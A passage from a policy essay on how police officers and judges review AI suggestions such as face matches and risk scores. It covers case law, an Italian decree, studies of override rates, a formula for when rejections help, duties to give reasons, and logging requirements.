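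*The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) explains that the force divides London into a grid of hexagons, scores each one using three years of crime data, and treats the worst quarter in each local command area as crime hotspots. Officers may also draw on "operational experience", which the claimants thought too subjective. The judges read the phrase as the knowledge of the force as a whole, not one officer's hunch. They added that human rights law allows a policy to leave some discretion, as long as it has enough rules to prevent arbitrary decisions.

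The ruling is narrower than the publicity suggested. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate, so the court did not decide whether the force needs the cameras. It also refused to consider permanent cameras, such as those in Croydon, because it found the question speculative. Thompson has said he intends to appeal. Above all, the case was about where the police point the cameras and whom they look for, so it offers little guidance on what the officers who stopped Thompson should have done when he told them the match was wrong.

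A legislature can restrict where police use the software and whom they put on the watchlist, and still leave officers free to reject an alert. Those restrictions limit the power to interfere with people, while rejecting an alert usually means leaving someone alone. But officers can also abuse that freedom. If they dismissed alerts about white passers-by and stopped black passers-by who triggered alerts, they would be discriminating even if the software was equally accurate for both groups.

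Courts have paid less attention to searches made after a crime. Biometric Update reports that the UK's data protection regulator published audits of five police forces in August 2026, which found better compliance for live cameras than for searches of stored images. Alvi Choudhury's arrest began with a search of stored images. The government plans to include a legal framework for police biometrics in its Police Reform Bill, which would be a natural place for rules on rejecting a match.

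### Guidance for the person who checks

In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the EU's highest court considered how a person should review a computer's suggestion. The case concerned an EU law under which airlines send passengers' booking data to a special unit in each country. Software compares the data with police databases and with patterns that might indicate terrorism or serious crime, and a member of staff must review each match individually before the unit passes it on. The court noted that at least five out of six people the software flagged in 2018 and 2019 were found on review to have been wrongly matched.

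The court held that each country must set clear and precise rules to guide the reviewers, with objective criteria for deciding whether a match is sound. The criteria should help reviewers treat similar cases alike and notice discrimination. Authorities must also, where appropriate, prefer the result of the human review to the computer's. The court ruled out self-learning software that could change its own criteria without human review, partly because people might be unable to find out why it had flagged someone.

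The ruling is about airline passengers and does not bind British courts, but its reasoning suits face matches well. An officer told only to "check the match" must do so without being told how. Criteria could require the detective to compare ears and scars, estimate both men's ages, explain any visible difference and find out whether Hale could have been in town. These criteria would have made officers account for Alvi Choudhury's beard, which he says the burglar did not have.

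Criteria can also be too rigid. If a policy said that five matching features were enough to confirm a match, the detective would have to confirm the match to Hale even if she doubted it. A fixed total would replace the reviewer's judgement, but the court asked for guidance that supports it.

### Italy's decree

Under Italy's Legislative Decree 160/2026, which took effect on 30 September 2026, a prosecutor must normally obtain a reasoned authorisation from a judge to use live facial recognition during an investigation. The authorisation must state the offence, the person sought, the area and the duration, which may not exceed a week unless extended, according to TecnoAndroid's *Riconoscimento facciale AI, la polizia lo usa dal 30 settembre* (2026). LSDI's *Decreto IA in vigore* (2026) reports that a qualified person must verify an AI result and document the check before the result is used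 in any measure that affects someone's rights.

How much this adds is debatable. The government's explanatory report on the June draft, published by Sistema Penale, said the decree created no new duties beyond those in the AI Act. If that is also true of the final version, a defence lawyer may struggle to show that police already owe a duty of oversight that the EU has postponed to December 2027. *L'Ia alle forze di polizia*, an opinion piece on the draft in Domani, objected that the final human check is no guarantee without adequate training.

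The decree also adds a crime to the criminal code. A professional user of a high-risk system who intentionally omits human oversight can go to prison if the omission endangers life or safety. According to Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gross negligence is punishable only for people at other stages, such as designing or selling the system. An Italian officer who carelessly approved a match with Hale would not commit this offence. Even if the officer deliberately skipped the check, a prosecutor might struggle to prove that a night in a cell had endangered Hale's safety. It is also unclear whether "professional user" means the officer or the force. The offence at least gives officers no reason to accept a doubtful match, because it does not punish them for rejecting one.

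Civil claims may matter more to someone in Hale's position. If a defendant breached an AI Act duty and harm followed, Italian courts will presume that the breach caused the harm unless the defendant proves otherwise, according to Studio Cataldi's *IA* (2026).

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights published a report in 2026 on police use of remote biometric identification, with case studies from Italy and five other member states. Biometric Update's *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition* quotes the agency's warning about "how quickly measures framed as exceptional can start to feel routine". The agency wants strict safeguards in place before police use a system. Forces that adopt face searches now but wait until December 2027 to add a second check will have to persuade officers to slow down after more than a year of working without one.

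## How often do people reject AI suggestions, and are they right when they do?

A right to reject a match protects Hale only if officers tend to reject the wrong suggestions and keep the right ones. Researchers have barely measured this in real police work, though they have a few counts of how often people reject suggestions. Spanish officers changed about 5% of VioGén's risk levels, judges in an American trial departed from about 30% of a score's recommendations, and London officers dismissed 38% of camera alerts in a set of early trials. The best evidence on whether people are right to reject suggestions comes from judges. It suggests that many override badly, a few do better than the software, and the result depends heavily on how good the software was.

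### An experiment with Dutch officers

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Just like I thought*, showed street officers a mock version of a system that the Dutch police were developing to predict how offenders would flee. Each officer read up to three scenarios (a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing) and chose between two places to block the escape, one of which the software recommended. The researchers had already interviewed officers to learn which place most would choose, so they could make the recommendation match or contradict an officer's likely instinct. In the robbery, for example, officers expected the robbers to head for the motorway. Some versions added a one-sentence explanation of the recommendation.

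About 400 officers received the survey in spring 2021, and the final sample was 124 officers who gave 294 responses. On a scale from 1 to 7, their trust in advice that fitted their instinct averaged about 5.25, with or without an explanation. Their trust in advice that went against it averaged 4.73 without an explanation and 4.98 with one. The estimated effect of advice agreeing with instinct was 0.38 points and statistically significant, while the estimated effect of an explanation was 0.13 points and not significant.

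Selten and colleagues conclude that officers do not trust software blindly and follow it when it confirms what they already think. The figures support a milder version of that conclusion. Even advice that contradicted the officers' instinct scored above the midpoint of 4 for trust. Each extra point of trust was associated with a little over a quarter higher odds of following the advice, so a gap of 0.38 points would raise the odds by only about 10%. Instinct may also affect the choice in ways the trust questions did not measure.

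The experiment also cannot show whether the officers chose well, because the crimes were invented and neither place was the right answer. The researchers excluded a group of responses given without any advice from their analysis because it did not test their hypotheses. Those responses might have shown how many officers chose a place because the software suggested it.

An officer who accepts suggestions that fit what she already believes will catch some errors and miss others. A detective who assumes that burglars work close to home will carefully check a match with a man who lives 100 miles away, but she might not check at all if he lives two streets from the burglary. If she doesn't check, her agreement adds little evidence that the software is right.

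Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found a more troubling version of this habit, also in the Netherlands. They asked people to assess teachers and gave them a prediction that other evidence contradicted. They found no automation bias, since people followed an algorithm's prediction no more readily than a human expert's. But people were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The pattern did not appear when the researchers repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants, shortly after a national scandal over an algorithm that had discriminated against parents claiming childcare benefits. They suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If detectives share the habit, they will check matches with black suspects less carefully, and some software makes the most mistakes on those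 matches.

The workplace also affects whether officers reject suggestions. Selten and colleagues cite research in which Dutch officers treated a crime prediction system as a "helping hand", while German officers found it harder to depart from a similar one. Later police research has added more theory than counts of how often officers reject suggestions. In *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet*, Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer (2025) propose a model of when officers will rely on a suggestion to the right degree. In the model, an officer can follow the suggestion, reject it or cross-check it.

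### Alerts on London streets

The closest thing to a field test dates from 2018 and 2019, when Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex attended six of the Metropolitan Police's trials of live facial recognition. They analysed 42 alerts. Officers watching the system dismissed 16 as not credible. Their colleagues went after the people flagged in the other 26, lost four in the crowd and stopped 22. The system had misidentified 14 of the people stopped and correctly identified the other eight.

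The officers rejected more than a third of the alerts, so they were not approving them automatically. They still accepted many wrong ones, and nearly two-thirds of the people they stopped were not the people they wanted. Nobody identified the 16 passers-by they dismissed. If all 16 of those alerts were wrong, the officers caught 16 of at least 30 errors, or about half. If some were right, the officers caught a smaller share of the errors and also let wanted people go.

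The software has changed since then. In Western Australia's 2026 trial, the force counted only 3% of alerts as wrong. A more accurate tool also makes it harder for people to check its alerts correctly, as simple arithmetic shows.

### When rejecting makes things worse

Take software that answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether Hale is the man in the footage. An officer who rejects a wrong answer puts it right, and an officer who rejects a right answer spoils it. Let *r* be the share of suggestions that officers reject, and *q* the share of those rejected suggestions that were wrong. Rejections then correct *rq* of all outcomes and spoil *r*(1 − *q*), so the share of correct outcomes changes by

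*rq* − *r*(1 − *q*) = *r*(2*q* − 1).

The change is positive only if *q* is above one half.

Suppose the software makes 1,000 suggestions and 900 are right. Officers reject 100 suggestions, 30 of them wrong and 70 right. They correct 30 outcomes and make 70 wrong, so the number of correct outcomes falls from 900 to 860. The formula gives the same fall of four percentage points, since 0.1 × (0.6 − 1) = −0.04.

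These officers are three times better than chance at spotting errors, since only about ten of 100 suggestions picked at random would have been wrong. They still do harm, because most of an accurate tool's suggestions are right, including most of those that look doubtful to a person. If officers in the Western Australian trial had caught all nine incorrect alerts but also dismissed ten correct ones, they would have lowered the number of correct outcomes.

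The burglary search is at the other extreme. In the worked example, a match had only about a 4% chance of being the burglar, so a detective who rejected every match unread would be right about 96% of the time. She would also miss every burglar the search found, which is a good reason not to judge officers by the share of their rejections that turn out to be correct.

### Weighing the two mistakes

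The formula treats a wrongful arrest and a missed burglar as equally bad, but few people would. Let *A* be the harm from acting on a wrong suggestion and *M* the harm from rejecting a right one. Each correct rejection prevents *A* and each mistaken one causes *M*. If *q* is the share of rejections that are correct, rejections do more good than harm when *qA* is greater than (1 − *q*)*M*, which means *q* must be above *M* / (*A* + *M*).

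| How the two mistakes compare | Share of rejected suggestions that must have been wrong |
| --- | --- |
| Equally bad | More than 50% |
| Acting on a wrong suggestion is three times as bad | More than 25% |
| Acting on a wrong suggestion is ten times as bad | More than 9% |
| Rejecting a right suggestion is ten times as bad | More than 91% |

The officers in the example had a *q* of 30%. If a wrongful arrest is three times as bad as a missed offender, their 30 good rejections prevent 90 units of harm and their 70 bad ones cause 70. On these weights, their record is acceptable even though most of their rejections were wrong.

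The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, this makes one wrongful arrest as bad as ten missed offenders. If police arrested on all 1,000 suggestions, the 100 wrongful arrests would be as bad as missing 1,000 offenders. If they ignored all 1,000, they would miss 900. Anyone who holds that view should therefore oppose arrests based only on a 90% accurate tool, with or without an officer's veto, and should want independent evidence that helps separate the 900 offenders from the 100 innocent people.

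When an AI warns that someone is in danger, wrongly dismissing the warning is worse than wrongly acting on it. If ignoring a correct warning is ten times as bad as making an unnecessary visit, an officer should dismiss warnings only if more than 91% of those she dismisses are false. Few officers could show that they meet this standard, which is a good argument for VioGén's rule that officers may raise its risk rating but not lower it.

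The weights are a political choice, and the estimates of harm are rough. For instance, police who reject the AI's suggestion of Hale may still catch the burglar if a fingerprint turns up next week.

### What judges do with a score

Judges in parts of the United States receive a score that predicts whether a defendant will miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. Researchers can check judges' decisions against court records of these outcomes, but only for defendants who were released. If a judge jails someone the score rated safe, researchers can't tell whether the score was right.

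Random assignment of cases helps with this, because strict and lenient judges then receive similar defendants. The behaviour of the people lenient judges release gives some idea of what the people jailed by strict judges would have done.

Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang used random assignment to study 62 bail judges. In the 2023 version of their paper, they reported that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. They also reported that most judges' overrides were no better than random. In the example above, rejecting suggestions at random would mean that 10 of the 100 rejected suggestions were wrong, instead of 30.

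In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review research on judges and risk scores and describe what seemed to separate the better judges from the weaker ones. The better judges were less likely to release defendants with violent charges or aggravating circumstances in the case file. The weaker ones were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which did little to predict misconduct. Both groups used facts that the score left out, but only the better judges chose facts that mattered. These findings rest on 62 judges and are suggestive at best.

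Judges did better in the first randomised trial in real courtrooms, which covered 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. Kosuke Imai and colleagues compared judges' decisions with and without a widely used score, the Public Safety Assessment. Judges who had the score followed its recommendation about 70% of the time, and their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges deciding without it. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues, who also analysed the trial, found that the recommendations alone would have produced more errors than the judges made, partly by requiring cash bail from people who would not have reoffended.

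Together, these results imply that the judges' rejections improved on the score, so *q* was probably above one half. But even with that improvement, the judges did only about as well as they would have without any score. The trial tested one score in one county, and a trial of its size could miss a small effect.

Judges may also reject a tool's sentencing advice for reasons other than risk. Virginia introduced a risk tool in 2003 to help judges keep lower-risk offenders out of prison. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges often departed from its advice and relied on it less over time. Judges were lenient with young defendants even though young people are more likely to reoffend. This fits a long tradition of holding the young less to blame, so a judge may have read the risk correctly and still had a legitimate reason to reject the advice. Race also predicted departures from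 the advice, with longer sentences for black defendants, and no such tradition can excuse that. Stevenson and Doleac estimated that if judges had always followed the tool, they would have jailed fewer people but reoffending would have been slightly higher.

### From the courtroom to the detective's desk

Like the judges, police officers who override software bring in extra facts, some of them useless. Hale's home address, for example, is a reason to doubt the match, but how strong a reason depends on how often burglars travel 100 miles, which the detective probably doesn't know. Officers' results probably also vary, as the judges' did, so a force that looked only at its average would miss both its best reviewers and its worst.

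A judge has to decide at the hearing, whereas a detective can usually wait and cross-check the AI's suggestion. The judge is also guessing about the future. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a prediction of reoffending concerns an event that has not happened, so neither the software nor the official can check it when the decision is made. The burglary Hale is suspected of has already happened, and a shift rota might quickly show whether he could have committed it. This is the best reason to expect detectives to be better than judges at deciding when to override the software, provided they look for such evidence.

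Finally, a judge who releases someone against the score's advice eventually learns whether that was a mistake, but a detective who drops Hale usually doesn't, because nobody investigates Hale any further. To estimate *q*, a force could copy Kent's random checks on closed cases and have a second detective make light inquiries into, say, one in ten rejected matches. Police would then be checking up on people whom an officer had already decided to leave alone, so the inquiries would have to be much less intrusive than getting phone records or visiting an employer.

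### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, thinks lawmakers have put far too much faith in human oversight of algorithms. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) covers 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for such oversight in government. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the EU's Law Enforcement Directive does. Others require more, such as Washington State's law, which lets public agencies use facial recognition for high-impact decisions only if a person meaningfully reviews them.

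He claims that these rules assume people can correct algorithms, while the great majority of the research suggests that they cannot do so reliably. He argues that the rules therefore do harm by making a faulty tool look safe enough to adopt, and by letting the company that sold it and the agency that bought it blame a junior official.

Alvi Choudhury's arrest closely fits the second step. The officers' own visual assessment failed to catch the error, and the force then cited that assessment to explain why the software was not responsible.

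Evidence from outside policing also supports the first step. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a laboratory study by Green and Yiling Chen in which people who saw an algorithm's advice predicted reoffending better than people who did not, but significantly worse than the algorithm alone. In *Humanwashing* (2026), Wilson, Swana and colleagues, who share Green's view, cite a survey of more than a hundred studies in which people and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses were in tasks that involved making decisions.

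That survey also found that people and AI together did better than either alone when the AI was not better than the people. A human check is therefore most useful where the human has knowledge the software lacks. If the software compares faces better than the detective does, having her compare them again may add little or even do harm. But asking where Hale was on the night gives her information the software doesn't have.

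Another reply, from Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, is that the available evidence does not show judges relying too heavily on scores, which they think should calm fears about automation bias. But this answers only part of Green's case. The judges in the Angelova study rejected the algorithm's advice freely and mostly did so badly, which is also a failure of oversight.

Better design might make the human check more effective. Sargeant and colleagues compare withholding uncertain predictions, so that the official decides unaided, with showing them alongside a warning flag. Withholding assumes that an unaided person does better on the hard cases, which is often untrue. It may also leave some ethnic groups with more unaided decisions than others, because software tends to be less certain about groups that are rare in its training data. Under British equality law, they prefer the flag. They do not claim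 that it improves decisions, and they note that people often struggle to interpret uncertainty. A flag on Hale's match would also need a real estimate of the chance that the match was right.

The law also has a reason to keep a person in charge that has little to do with accuracy. Under *O'Hara*, the constable must answer in court for the arrest, and a citizen can cross-examine her. Green could reply that a constable who has to answer for a tool she neither chose nor tested is a poor substitute for the people who did.

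He would keep human oversight because, he says, abandoning it would leave governments dependent on automated judgments. But he would shift the burden to the agency, which would have to justify the tool in writing, with evidence that the proposed human checks work and that the tool improves people's decisions. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the tool until it had approval.

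Most police forces would struggle to write that document for face searches, because there is almost no evidence on how well officers check matches. A strict version of Green's rule would also be circular, since a force cannot measure how its officers handle a tool they are not allowed to use. A legislature could solve this by allowing a short trial in which officers review matches, some of them known to be false, before anyone acts on a match in a real case. Public approval is a weaker safeguard than the evidence, because most voters will never appear on a candidate list and may approve a tool whose mistakes fall on a minority.

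## Should officers have to give reasons for rejecting a suggestion, for following it, or for both?

A *duty to give reasons* for following or rejecting an AI suggestion makes the choice it covers a little harder. The best evidence comes from bail judges, New York street officers and American doctors, who took an action less often after they had to explain it. After a face match, the detective should therefore have to explain most when she acts against Hale, and write only a short note if she drops him as a suspect.

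### Three designs

Under a rejection-only rule, the detective would have to give written reasons for dropping Hale but not for pursuing him. *When AI informs the decision*, a guide for American jails by Fleming and Broaddus, comes close to this design. Its note for staff covers what the tool recommended, what the staff member decided, what fact explains any difference and who reviewed the decision, so staff who agree with the tool don't have to explain why.

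Under *Hough*, English law already protects a detective better when she follows the software than when she rejects it. A rule requiring reasons only for rejections would add paperwork to them, giving a tired officer one more reason to go along with a doubtful match.

If officers had to give reasons only for following a suggestion, the detective would have to explain why she pursued Hale. She would drop weak matches more readily, along with some correct ones. But she would not have to explain why she dropped them, so the rule would not expose a detective who rejected matches out of favouritism or racial bias.

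If a detective had to write equally long notes explaining her choice whether she followed or rejected a suggestion, the duty would favour neither. Virginia's 2025 bill originally took this form. The detective could still avoid giving a reason by not opening the AI's list of candidates, so the rule would have to treat a list left unanswered for, say, two weeks as a rejection that needs a reason.

The right rule also depends on what the software suggests. When it warns about a violent husband, rejecting the warning is riskier than following it. Requiring reasons only for rejection would therefore push officers toward the safer choice, as VioGén's ban on lowering the risk level does.

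### Kentucky's bail judges

In June 2011 Kentucky began recommending that judges release defendants with low or moderate risk scores without requiring money. Judges could override the recommendation, but *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?* notes that they had to give a reason. Giving one took little effort. Judges usually decided bail in a few minutes by telephone, and according to Albright (2024), *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, they could override by saying a few words, such as "flight risk", to the court officer on the line.

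Judges were already receiving the risk levels before June 2011, and the method of calculating them did not change that month. Albright could therefore estimate the recommendation's effect by comparing low-risk and moderate-risk defendants with high-risk defendants, for whom the law recommended nothing. She used about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. Release without money bail rose by 10 to 15 percentage points among the defendants the recommendation covered, an increase of roughly half.

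Her explanation is that the recommendation changed who would take the blame. Suppose a judge thinks a defendant has a 20% chance of offending if released, and that the blame would do her 10 units of harm if he did. Releasing him has an expected harm to her of 2 units. Requiring money would put him in jail half the time, which would do her 3 units of harm, so its expected harm is 1.5 and she requires money. Once the legislature recommends release, she can say that she followed its advice, and the harm from blame falls to perhaps 6 units. Release now has an expected harm of 1.2, so she releases him, although he is no less dangerous than before. In this invented example, the recommendation changes her decision without adding any information about the defendant.

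The recommendation and the duty to give a reason took effect together, so the study cannot show how much the duty contributed. The duty probably did little to stop judges from overriding the recommendation. Before the law, judges released 32% of all defendants without money bail, although 90% had low or moderate scores. Even after the increase, judges must still have been overriding the recommendation in roughly half of the cases it covered.

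The increase also faded as judges drifted back towards their old habits, according to Megan Stevenson, who studied the reform. The Intercept (2020) reports that more than half of it had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. Nobody supervised how judges used the scores, and judges faced no penalty for ignoring them. Kentucky also replaced its scoring tool in mid-2013, so habit may not explain all of the decline.

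The reasons did not ensure equal treatment either. A 2019 study cited by The Intercept found that judges overrode moderate scores to require money bail more often for black defendants than for white ones. Albright attributes most of the gap in her own data to differences between judges, since those who handled more black defendants responded less to the recommendation. A judge can say "flight risk" about anyone, so a listener could not have told whether the judge would have said the same about a white defendant with the same score.

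Software used by police usually recommends the harsher step, so it gives officers cover for being harsh rather than lenient. Albright quotes a school therapist on how hard it is to overrule a tool that rates someone as high risk: "you're just going to let them go?" A detective who drops a 91% match could expect the same question from her sergeant.

### Reasons that nobody can challenge

Virginia requires more writing than Kentucky did. Under section 19.2-298.01 of the state's code, a judge who imposes a sentence above or below the sentencing guidelines must file a written explanation. But under the same section, a judge's failure to comply is not grounds for appeal, so a judge who files a vague explanation, or none, risks little.

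Virginia's sentencing commission has reported that judges stay within the guidelines in about four out of five cases. The duty to explain may help, but the state originally based the guidelines on judges' past sentences, so judges already had reason to agree with them. Judges have been much less willing to follow the state's risk tool. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), who compare the two states, conclude that the effects of such tools "depend crucially on how judges use them".

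A federal court took a stricter view of unexplained decisions in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. *Judging Risk* recounts that judges there departed from recommendations to release defendants as much as 66% of the time, and that an appeals court upheld a finding that the bail system was arbitrary in practice and violated the Constitution. In its 2018 ruling, *ODonnell v. Harris County*, the appeals court required judges to state reasons specific to the case before setting bail that a defendant could not pay. It did not require written findings, because the county held so many hearings. Judges therefore had to give reasons for setting such bail whether or not they were departing from a recommendation.

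### New York's stop reports

The closest evidence from policing concerns street stops in New York, where officers stopped nearly 700,000 people in 2011. Officers recorded each stop on a form made up mostly of tick boxes. They also had to write the details in their notebooks but did not have to hand the notes in. On 5 March 2013 the chief of patrol ordered officers to photocopy the notes that justified each stop and give the copies to a supervisor after every shift. Lawyers suing the city over the stops had asked the court for a similar change only the day before, so officers probably had no warning.

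Mummolo, in *Modern Police Tactics, Police-Citizen Interactions, and the Prospects for Reform*, examined about 830,000 stops between 2008 and 2015 in which officers suspected someone of carrying an illegal weapon. Before the order, officers found a weapon in about 3.5% of these stops. On the day of the order, the rate rose by one to five percentage points, depending on the statistical model. The number of stops fell by 50 or more a day in most models, while the number that produced a weapon did not detectably change, so officers had mainly given up stops that would have found nothing.

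The order may not have improved anyone's judgement, though the people whom officers no longer stopped benefited regardless. Abrams, Fang and Goonetilleke, in *Do Cops Know Who to Stop?*, found that success rates generally rose in 2020 too, when the pandemic and the protests after George Floyd's murder caused stops to fall steeply. Officers who make fewer stops may drop the weakest ones first. But in Mummolo's data, New York's stops had already fallen sharply in 2012 without the success rate improving, which is some reason to credit the order.

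Officers already had to write down their reasons before March 2013, but now a supervisor would receive them. "They're really watching us now," one officer remembered thinking. Mummolo interviewed only six officers, but their accounts fit the timing and suggest that a detective's note about Hale would change little if it stayed in her own notebook.

Even after the order, officers found no weapon in more than nine in ten weapon stops. Mummolo found no evidence that the order closed the racial gap in success rates, and found some evidence that the improvement was larger in whiter neighbourhoods.

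He also checked whether officers had disguised failed weapon stops as stops for something else, and found no sign of it. A detective could more easily evade a rule about AI suggestions by leaving the software out of her account and writing that a colleague had recognised Hale. The duty to give reasons would therefore have to apply to the arrest itself, and officers would have to be asked specifically whether software played any part.

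### A trial with doctors

The only randomised evidence on this question comes from medicine. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for coughs and colds that antibiotics cannot cure. Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, tested several ways to reduce this. The trial covered 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles (EBSCO, *Behavioral Interventions Help Reduce Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescriptions for Acute Respiratory Infections*). In some practices, a doctor who ordered an antibiotic for such an illness had to type a justification into the patient's record, but a doctor who cancelled the order did not have to write anything.

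Inappropriate antibiotic prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% in practices that required doctors to justify it, according to MDedge's *Behavioral interventions cut inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*. It also fell from 24.1% to 13.1% in practices with none of the measures, perhaps because doctors there knew that researchers were watching. The justifications therefore account for about seven points of the eighteen-point fall. Emails comparing doctors with their best-performing colleagues worked about as well, which may interest a police force that wants less paperwork.

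A much smaller pilot, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, found no benefit from requiring justifications. Prescribing fell by 8.0 points among three clinicians who had to justify themselves and by 8.6 points among four who did not. With so few people, the pilot could easily have missed an effect as large as the one in the main trial. Meeker's team later reported that the benefit of requiring justifications faded in the year after the prompts stopped, so a police force that dropped the duty after a trial period would probably see old habits return.

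In Kentucky, New York and the antibiotic trial, people had to explain the more intrusive choice, which was demanding money, stopping someone or prescribing a drug. A rejection-only rule for face matches would instead require officers to explain holding back, which none of these studies tested. If the same effect applied, such a rule would lead officers to pursue people like Hale more often.

### Matching the reason to the intrusion

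The duty could start small and grow as the detective's actions intrude further on Hale's life.

| Step | What the detective would write |
| --- | --- |
| Log Hale as a lead | A code and one sentence on why the match is worth checking |
| Ask his employer about his shifts | Which features match, which differ, and why this is a sensible next step |
| Apply to search his home | All of the above, plus the evidence against him apart from the match and anything that points away from him |
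| Arrest him | All of the above, plus why the arrest is necessary and how far her suspicion depends on the match |

English law already covers part of the last row. The code of practice on arrest, Code G, requires the arresting officer to record the circumstances of the offence and why the arrest was necessary, at the time of the arrest if practicable. Under the code, the officer does not have to record whether software suggested the person arrested.

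A rejection would normally need only a code and a sentence. The detective should write more if she drops Hale after finding strong evidence against him, because leaving that decision unexplained would look suspicious. For a warning that someone is in danger, the table's requirements would be reversed, so an officer would write one line for sending an extra patrol and a full explanation for doing nothing.

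### What counts as a reason

Choosing a reason from a drop-down menu is quick, and a force can count the results. If officers rejected 200 matches in a year because the candidate was the wrong age, the force would know to raise the problem with the supplier. But a menu lets an officer choose a phrase without thinking. In the lawsuit over New York's stops, the court found that officers had ticked "furtive movements", which could describe reaching for a gun or looking for keys, on about four in ten forms.

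Free text can fail in the same way. Fleming and Broaddus describe two jail officers whose notes were little better than "gut feeling". Their jail is a composite of several real ones, and they sell advice on keeping such notes, so the example illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is. A sensible form would include a code, for counting, and a sentence stating a fact that someone else could check.

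For the burglary, the difference might look like this.

| Decision | Poor reason | Good reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Make inquiries about Hale | "Strong match, 91%." | "Scar above left eyebrow visible in both images. Ears hidden in the footage. Second candidate scored 90%. Nothing else links Hale to the town, so I will check his shifts before doing anything else." |
| Reject Hale | "Not him." | "Employer's door log shows Hale at work from 6 p.m. to 2 a.m. The burglary was at 9.40 p.m., 100 miles away." |

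The reason "Strong match, 91%" only repeats the software's output, so it cannot show that the detective thought about the match. The good reason for making inquiries also includes a weakness in the match, that the ears are hidden.

When officers write their reasons matters as much as how they word them. A detective who writes hers after the arrest already knows whether Hale had an alibi or confessed, and she may sincerely misremember what persuaded her beforehand. The software could prevent this by requiring a timestamped note before it produces an arrest or warrant form. Officers responding to a live camera alert would have to write their reasons afterwards, before the end of the shift.

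A language model could defeat the purpose of requiring reasons, because it could turn Hale's file into a fluent, specific justification in seconds and the detective could sign it without having thought about the match. Under *O'Hara*, the question is what she herself suspected and why. The rule should therefore forbid officers from using software to generate their reasons, even where a force allows it for other reports.

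### Paperwork and defensive policing

Police officers already spend much of their time writing. UK forces run about 25,000 face searches a month. If each needed a two-minute note, the time that Fleming and Broaddus aim for, the notes would take about 830 hours a month, the work of five or six full-time officers across the country. Ten-minute notes would take about 28 officers. The burden becomes unreasonable if officers must explain every photograph on every list. With 20 photographs a list and two minutes for each, the notes would occupy about 110 officers, who would soon start pasting the same sentence. One note per search, with a fuller one for any person the police pursue, would avoid most of that.

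Defensive policing is a more serious objection. An officer who expects criticism for every stop or arrest may do less, even when she ought to act. One of the New York officers told Mummolo that the order was "forcing people to not get involved" where they once would have. If detectives reacted to face matches in the same way, they would drop some correct ones, which would harm householders.

In New York, the number of weapons found did not drop when the order took effect, and weekly homicides did not jump. Officers did recover fewer weapons in later years. The order may have contributed, but Mummolo cannot separate its effect from those of the city's lost lawsuit and its change of mayor and police commissioner. A detective has an easier way to be cautious than a patrol officer who sees a bulge in a stranger's jacket. She can ask for Hale's shift rota, and under the rule in the table, one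 or two sentences would be enough for that.

Officers also fear that a supervisor will use their notes against them. In Fleming and Broaddus's example, the two jail officers wrote almost nothing because another jail had once used a similar form to build a disciplinary case against a colleague. Their notes improved after a supervisor explained that the jail would not punish a well-reasoned override. The jail would have to keep that promise. How supervisors should review officers' reasons is a matter of enforcement.

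A note can also protect the officer. If the constable had written a few lines on the morning of Gerard O'Hara's arrest, the court would have seen what the constable knew, and both sides might have spent fewer years arguing about it.

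## What must be recorded, and can the defence see it?

The detective's notes help Hale only if the police keep them and his lawyer can read them. Several laws already require police to keep records when they use AI, but most of these records show only that officers used the software, not whom else it suggested or why officers dropped those people. That may be what an innocent defendant most needs to know.

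### Logs in European systems

Article 25 of the EU's Law Enforcement Directive requires police to log what they do with personal data in automated systems, including consulting, changing, combining or disclosing it. When someone consults data, the log must make it possible to establish the date, time and justification and, as far as possible, who consulted it. Police can use the logs in criminal proceedings.

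In an EU country, the log would therefore show that the detective opened Hale's record at 10.15 on a Tuesday, and perhaps give a case number as the justification. It would not show that she thought the ears looked wrong. British police log even less, because the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 removed the duty to log a justification. The government argued that an officer who misuses a database is unlikely to enter an honest reason. That is true of an officer looking up a neighbour, but an honest officer's reasons are useful to a court.

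The AI Act adds two duties that apply from December 2027. Article 26 requires police to keep, for at least six months, the logs that a high-risk system generates automatically and that are under their control. For face searches, Article 12 requires these logs to record the time of use, the database searched, the image that led to a match and the people who verified the result. It does not require them to record what those people concluded.

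Police must keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. A force that deleted every log at six months would often do so before trial. In Angela Lipps's case, the face search came before her arrest and she then spent more than five months in jail, so a log kept for only six months might have been deleted before her release.

Police must also document each after-the-event biometric search in the relevant police file, according to the European Commission's text of Article 26. Regulators can ask to see that entry, without "sensitive operational data". They also receive an annual report. The article doesn't list what the entry must contain, so a single sentence saying that a search took place might be enough.

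### Reports drafted by software

American legislatures have concentrated on language models that write police reports. Utah was the first state to require police to disclose their use, and California was the second, as law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson explains in Kiowa County Press' *Concerns about AI-written police reports*.

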